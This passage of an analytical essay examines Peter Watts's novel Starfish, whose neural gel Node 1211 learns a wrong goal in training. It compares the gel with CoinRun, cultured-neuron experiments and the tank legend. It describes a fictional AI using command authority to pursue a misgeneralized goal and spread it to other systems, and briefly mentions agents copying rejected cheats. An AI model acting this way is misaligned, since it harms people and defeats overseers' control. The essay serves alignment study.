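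The cells received a brief, regular pulse on all electrodes when the paddle hit the ball and four seconds of unpredictable stimulation when it missed. This feedback was neither a reward like the gels' "positive reinforcement" nor a score. The researchers were testing a theory that neurons act to make their input more predictable. Over 399 sessions, the living cultures kept the ball in play longer after the first five minutes, while the controls, including chips without cells and a paddle driven by random noise, did not improve. In a further 486 sessions, the improvement over time disappeared when the researchers replaced the feedback with silence or removed it altogether.

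A preference for predictable input slightly resembles "Simpler Is Better", but under the theory neurons in general have that preference, while Node 1211 learned its rule from a particular job. The gel's training also had a lasting effect, whereas the cultures improved within a session but showed no significant improvement from day to day. The word "sentience" in the title means only that the cells respond to sensory impressions. A follow-up, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, compares cultures in the same system with deep reinforcement learning, the family of methods behind the CoinRun agent.

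### How far the rule travels

None of these experiments includes a change as large as Node 1211's. In CoinRun, the researchers moved one object and left the screen, controls and reward the same. The gel's inputs, subject and possible outputs all change at once, yet it keeps both its rule and its skill.

It is harder to believe that Node 1211 would keep its skill when moved to a new subject. A CoinRun agent that suddenly received ecological data would most likely press buttons aimlessly, which is a capability failure. Language models do carry skills from one subject to another, but they first learn from a huge range of text and receive every subject in the same form, whereas Node 1211 has only ever sorted files.

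The novel partly narrows the gap between the gel's training and its later task. Node 1211 sees the biosphere and Behemoth as two more self-copying information systems, and recognizes some of the copying routines. To the gel, the biosphere is a very large piece of wildlife. That makes its use of the old rule more natural, but it doesn't explain how a gel trained to sort files learned to model ecosystems and plan a rescue.

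### What the gel was allowed to do

The CoinRun agent's mistake lost it some points in a game. Murphy tells Rowan that Node 1211's mistake was dangerous because the gel had command authority, and the plot largely supports him. If the gel had only given advice, its preference for Behemoth would have led to a bad recommendation that someone could have refused.

The gel's authority does not account for all of the deaths. People chose to bury a nuclear weapon beside a fault, and even a gel that worked as intended might not have found a harmless moment to fire it. The rescue attempt only removed the consortium's chance of finding one. The later spread of Behemoth depends much more on the gel's authority, because Clarke would have died at the station if the shuttle had not come for her.

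The consortium could bypass the gel to fire the bomb, but it seems to have had no check on the gel's other orders. Requiring a human to approve each flight would probably have stopped the rescue, but it would not have stopped Node 1211 from passing its preference to other gels. Vaid's agents copied cheats that a reviewer had already rejected, which suggests that blocking an action is not enough to stop others from imitating it.

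A human veto would also have been hard to agree on, because the members didn't trust one another. A test before the handover would have been easier to agree on, since each member could have given the gel its own set of choices, including some between a simple system and a complex one that the gel was supposed to protect. Rowan recalls that nobody had considered that gels might have their own biases, so nobody looked for any. Even the right question might not have revealed the bias, since Rowan at first didn't see the significance of the gel's answer about checkers.

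## Who cites the gels, and what fiction can contribute to the argument

Few writers on AI safety seem to have used the gels as an example. Only two works since 1999 are known to connect them with the subject, both briefly: an essay that gives *Starfish* a single sentence, and an entry in an online catalogue of science fiction. Others may exist.

The essay is Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which seems to date mainly from 2017, with later additions. It traces a popular story about a neural network that learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks. Branwen lists the novel among the versions from the 1990s because it "may have alluded" to the story in the anecdote about the London subway disaster, which foreshadows the main plot twist. He adds that the twist also involves networks that appear to work well but generalize poorly.

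That description fits both the London gel and Node 1211 because it does not distinguish a system that becomes incompetent from one that competently pursues the wrong goal. Branwen did not need that distinction. He was documenting how a legend spread, and the novel interested him because it might have helped spread it.

The catalogue entry, the Extrapolated Futures Archive's *Autonomous AI Beyond Human Values*, is unsigned and undated. It describes the gels as directly relevant to alignment research and files them under specification gaming. In its account, people told the gels to protect simple systems from complex threats, and the gels generalized the directive. Nobody in the novel gives that order. If someone had, the label would be reasonable, since a gel that sided with Behemoth would be following the letter of a bad order. The entry also describes the gels as working to dismantle the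 biosphere, but Node 1211 plans only to save a copy of Behemoth.

The archive is a general reference work. According to (Roughly) Daily's *The future is already here*, someone using the name "Urubos" offers it to decision-makers looking for stories about problems like their own. It covers more than 1,900 stories, so inclusion is weak evidence that anyone in AI safety uses the gels as an example.

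The website Technovelgy also compared the gels to real laboratory work, calling a University of Reading robot that ran on rat neurons "a pretty exact match" for them. In *Whiney, Shiney, Cerebrospiney* (2008), Watts thought this a big overstatement but enjoyed the recognition, because few other authors seemed to have picked up on the idea of head cheese in the twentieth century. Such comparisons are about cultured neurons as a technology and leave aside what goes wrong in the novel.

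### Tanks and weather

In a common version of the tank legend, the US Army wants a neural network that can spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers train one on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, then test it on 100 more they had kept back. It gets every one right. The Pentagon runs its own test, and the network does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

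Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, told this version in 2008 and warned that it might not be true. Branwen tried to find him a proper source and failed. The earliest printed version he found is from 1992, by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called it a legend. Hubert Dreyfus dropped that word when he retold it in a book the same year. The versions differ in nearly every detail. In the Dreyfus version, the photos with tanks were the sunny ones. In others, the network has to tell American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood ones, and instead learns to detect the time of day or how the film was developed.

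Branwen thinks the legend probably grew out of a question. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk he had heard about half a century earlier on a network that detected tanks. He had suggested from the audience that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone ever showed he was right. The talk was most likely about a project by Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall, who seem to have processed their images in a way that removed overall brightness. Kanal remembered the method working well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which kept the results out of print. Branwen supposes that people gradually turned Fredkin's question into a fact as they repeated it.

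Watts could have known the legend, which was on television by 1991. Like the legend, his subway story has a perfect record, an irrelevant cue and a late discovery. It also has several features that Branwen associates with urban legends: Jarvis tells it second-hand, it is horrible and slightly funny, and it has a punchline. But Watts's note on the gels does not mention tanks, so we can only guess that he borrowed from the legend.

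Branwen advises against telling the tank story even as a useful fiction, because it teaches people nothing about how common such failures are. Researchers who build diagnostic tools need real cases to test them on. The story also encourages people to think of neural networks as toys whose mistakes are easy to spot. One of his real examples comes from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose team photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed differently on different days, and the classifier learned to use the bubbles instead of the insects to tell the classes apart.

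Another of his examples could serve the same purpose as the gels. In the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to attack tanks, using its own tanks for practice. The dogs then sought out Soviet tanks instead of German ones, apparently because they recognised the fuel. They had kept their skill at finding tanks but used it against the wrong side. Their behaviour is closer to Node 1211's than anything in the tank legend, and it involves real neurons.

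Branwen, though, worries more about systems that become good at the wrong thing because of a bad reward than about those that pursue the right goal but perform poorly because of careless data. A system trained on skewed data tends to make mistakes that can be used to correct it in the next round of training, but more data cannot repair a bad reward.

Node 1211 does not fit neatly on either side of this division. It does the wrong thing well because of a fault in its data, and the CoinRun agent shows that real systems can also have both problems. Letting the consortium learn from mistakes would not have helped much either, because a single mistake could destroy the only biosphere.

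### Watts's sources and opinions

The note on the gels at the end of *Starfish* cites two articles from *Discover*, a popular science magazine. One is an August 1992 profile of Masuo Aizawa, about which Watts adds, "I shudder to think where he's got to now." The other, from July 1992, describes Charles Thorpe's work at Carnegie Mellon University on neural networks that navigate complex terrain. That work is probably the model for the gels that fly lifters and steer mining robots. Watts gives no source for the idea that matters most for alignment, that a network might learn the wrong lesson.

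When Watts later presented the books as a warning, he stressed a broader problem, that nobody can read the thought processes of a network of cultured neurons. In *Head Cheese Gone Wild* (2008), he reacted to news that researchers at the Missouri University of Science and Technology planned to have such networks run power grids in half a dozen countries, and that traffic control and financial networks might follow. He said he had written a trilogy about "just this scenario" and that it "did not end well". His warning covers both the London gel and Node 1211, since in both cases people relied on a system whose reasoning they could not inspect.

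Watts does not expect machines to rebel. His *In Praise of Slavery* (2007) argues that intelligence does not create goals. People want to survive because natural selection wired their brains that way, and engineers can avoid doing the same to machines. He makes an exception for machines modelled on animal brains, which might inherit animal drives.

He gave much the same answer when a French interviewer asked about the gels, and he posted it as *Pursuant to Last Post's Comment Thread about Machine Suffering* (2012). He said that Skynet, the computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, would not fear for its life, because it lacks a limbic system, a set of brain structures involved in emotion.

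Alexander Kruel, a commenter, agreed about the fear but replied that an AI could be dangerous without any emotions if its goals conflicted with human values or required resources that humans need. He pointed to the paper *The Basic AI Drives*, which argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers prevent it. Another commenter mentioned the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns the universe into paperclips.

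Watts's novel supports Kruel on this point, since Node 1211 reports no emotions and still works against the biosphere. The novel also undercuts the advice to leave dangerous goals out of the wiring, because Rowan's technicians never put in a preference for simplicity, and training produced one without their knowledge. Watts left room for this in 2007, when he wrote that a machine could get goals only through "some process, like natural selection". Reinforcement could be such a process.

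### Evidence that an author made up

The standard objection to arguing from stories comes from Yudkowsky's 2007 essay on generalizing from fictional evidence. An author decides what happens in a story, so the story is not an observation of anything. Readers know this, but a vivid outcome comes to mind easily, so they may judge it more likely than the many outcomes that nobody has dramatised.

Detail makes the problem worse. The disaster in *Starfish* needs at least five things to happen. The gel must learn a wrong rule, keep its skills when its subject changes, escape proper testing, and have the authority to act. Its rule must also happen to favour the wrong side. Suppose each step has an even chance, given the ones before it. The probability of the whole sequence is then

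(1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3 percent.

These odds are invented, and the novel gives no basis for better ones. But someone who has just read about all five steps will probably guess higher than 3 percent, because each added step makes the plot more convincing even though it lowers the probability.

The last step depends entirely on Watts's decision to make the files simpler than the programs attacking them. The reverse choice would have left him without a plot, so nobody can use the novel to estimate how often a wrongly learned goal does harm.

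A story can still show that a failure is conceivable. One coherent counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a correct reward and a perfect record guarantee the right goal. Node 1211 is such a counterexample, although the invented case of the 1,000 decisions makes the same point without the novel's plot. The novel adds a machine that does enormous harm without hatred, fear or any wish to survive, which is a useful correction for readers who get their idea of dangerous AI from *Terminator*.

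Being conceivable is a low standard, however. Readers accept that Node 1211 keeps its skill in an unfamiliar subject because the plot depends on it, but that is not evidence that a real network could do the same.

Experiments since 2022 give firmer support, at least for the central idea that a system can learn a proxy goal from a correct reward. The CoinRun result would be just as strong if Watts had never written the book, and a fair assessment of his predictions would have to include his other speculations. The notes to *Starfish* cite a paper by the psychologists Bem and Honorton, who reported statistical evidence of telepathy, as support for the rifters' ability to sense nearby minds. They also cite Roger Penrose's books on quantum physics and consciousness. A reader in 1999 could not have told from the notes that the idea behind the gels would hold up better than the telepathy.

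People also often defend stories as memorable, and "Checkers" certainly is, since one word reveals the whole disaster. But the retellings suggest that readers remember the gel's preference and forget how it arose. The Extrapolated Futures Archive, TV Tropes and the reviewer in Ansible each get the origin wrong in a different way, and all three leave out the coincidence in the training data that makes the story relevant to alignment.

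The point of the tank legend has survived much better. People have changed the weather, the tanks and the army, but in nearly every version the network picks up a cue that its trainers overlooked. One likely reason is that this cue is the punchline, so nobody can tell the story without it. In *Starfish*, the punchline is the answer about checkers, and the explanation comes afterwards, in a dense passage of machine reasoning that is easy to leave out of a summary.

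Even remembering a story accurately may not change what people do. Watts told the science fiction magazine Lightspeed that he meant a later story, in which technology links human brains, to show what could go catastrophically wrong if the implants made by Neuralink worked exactly as advertised. A co-founder of Neuralink liked the story so much that she recommended it to a reading group at the University of Toronto. The founder of a major AI company, who hopes to build a hive mind himself, liked it too. Watts said that this made him wonder whether people had overstated "the value of SF as a cautionary medium".
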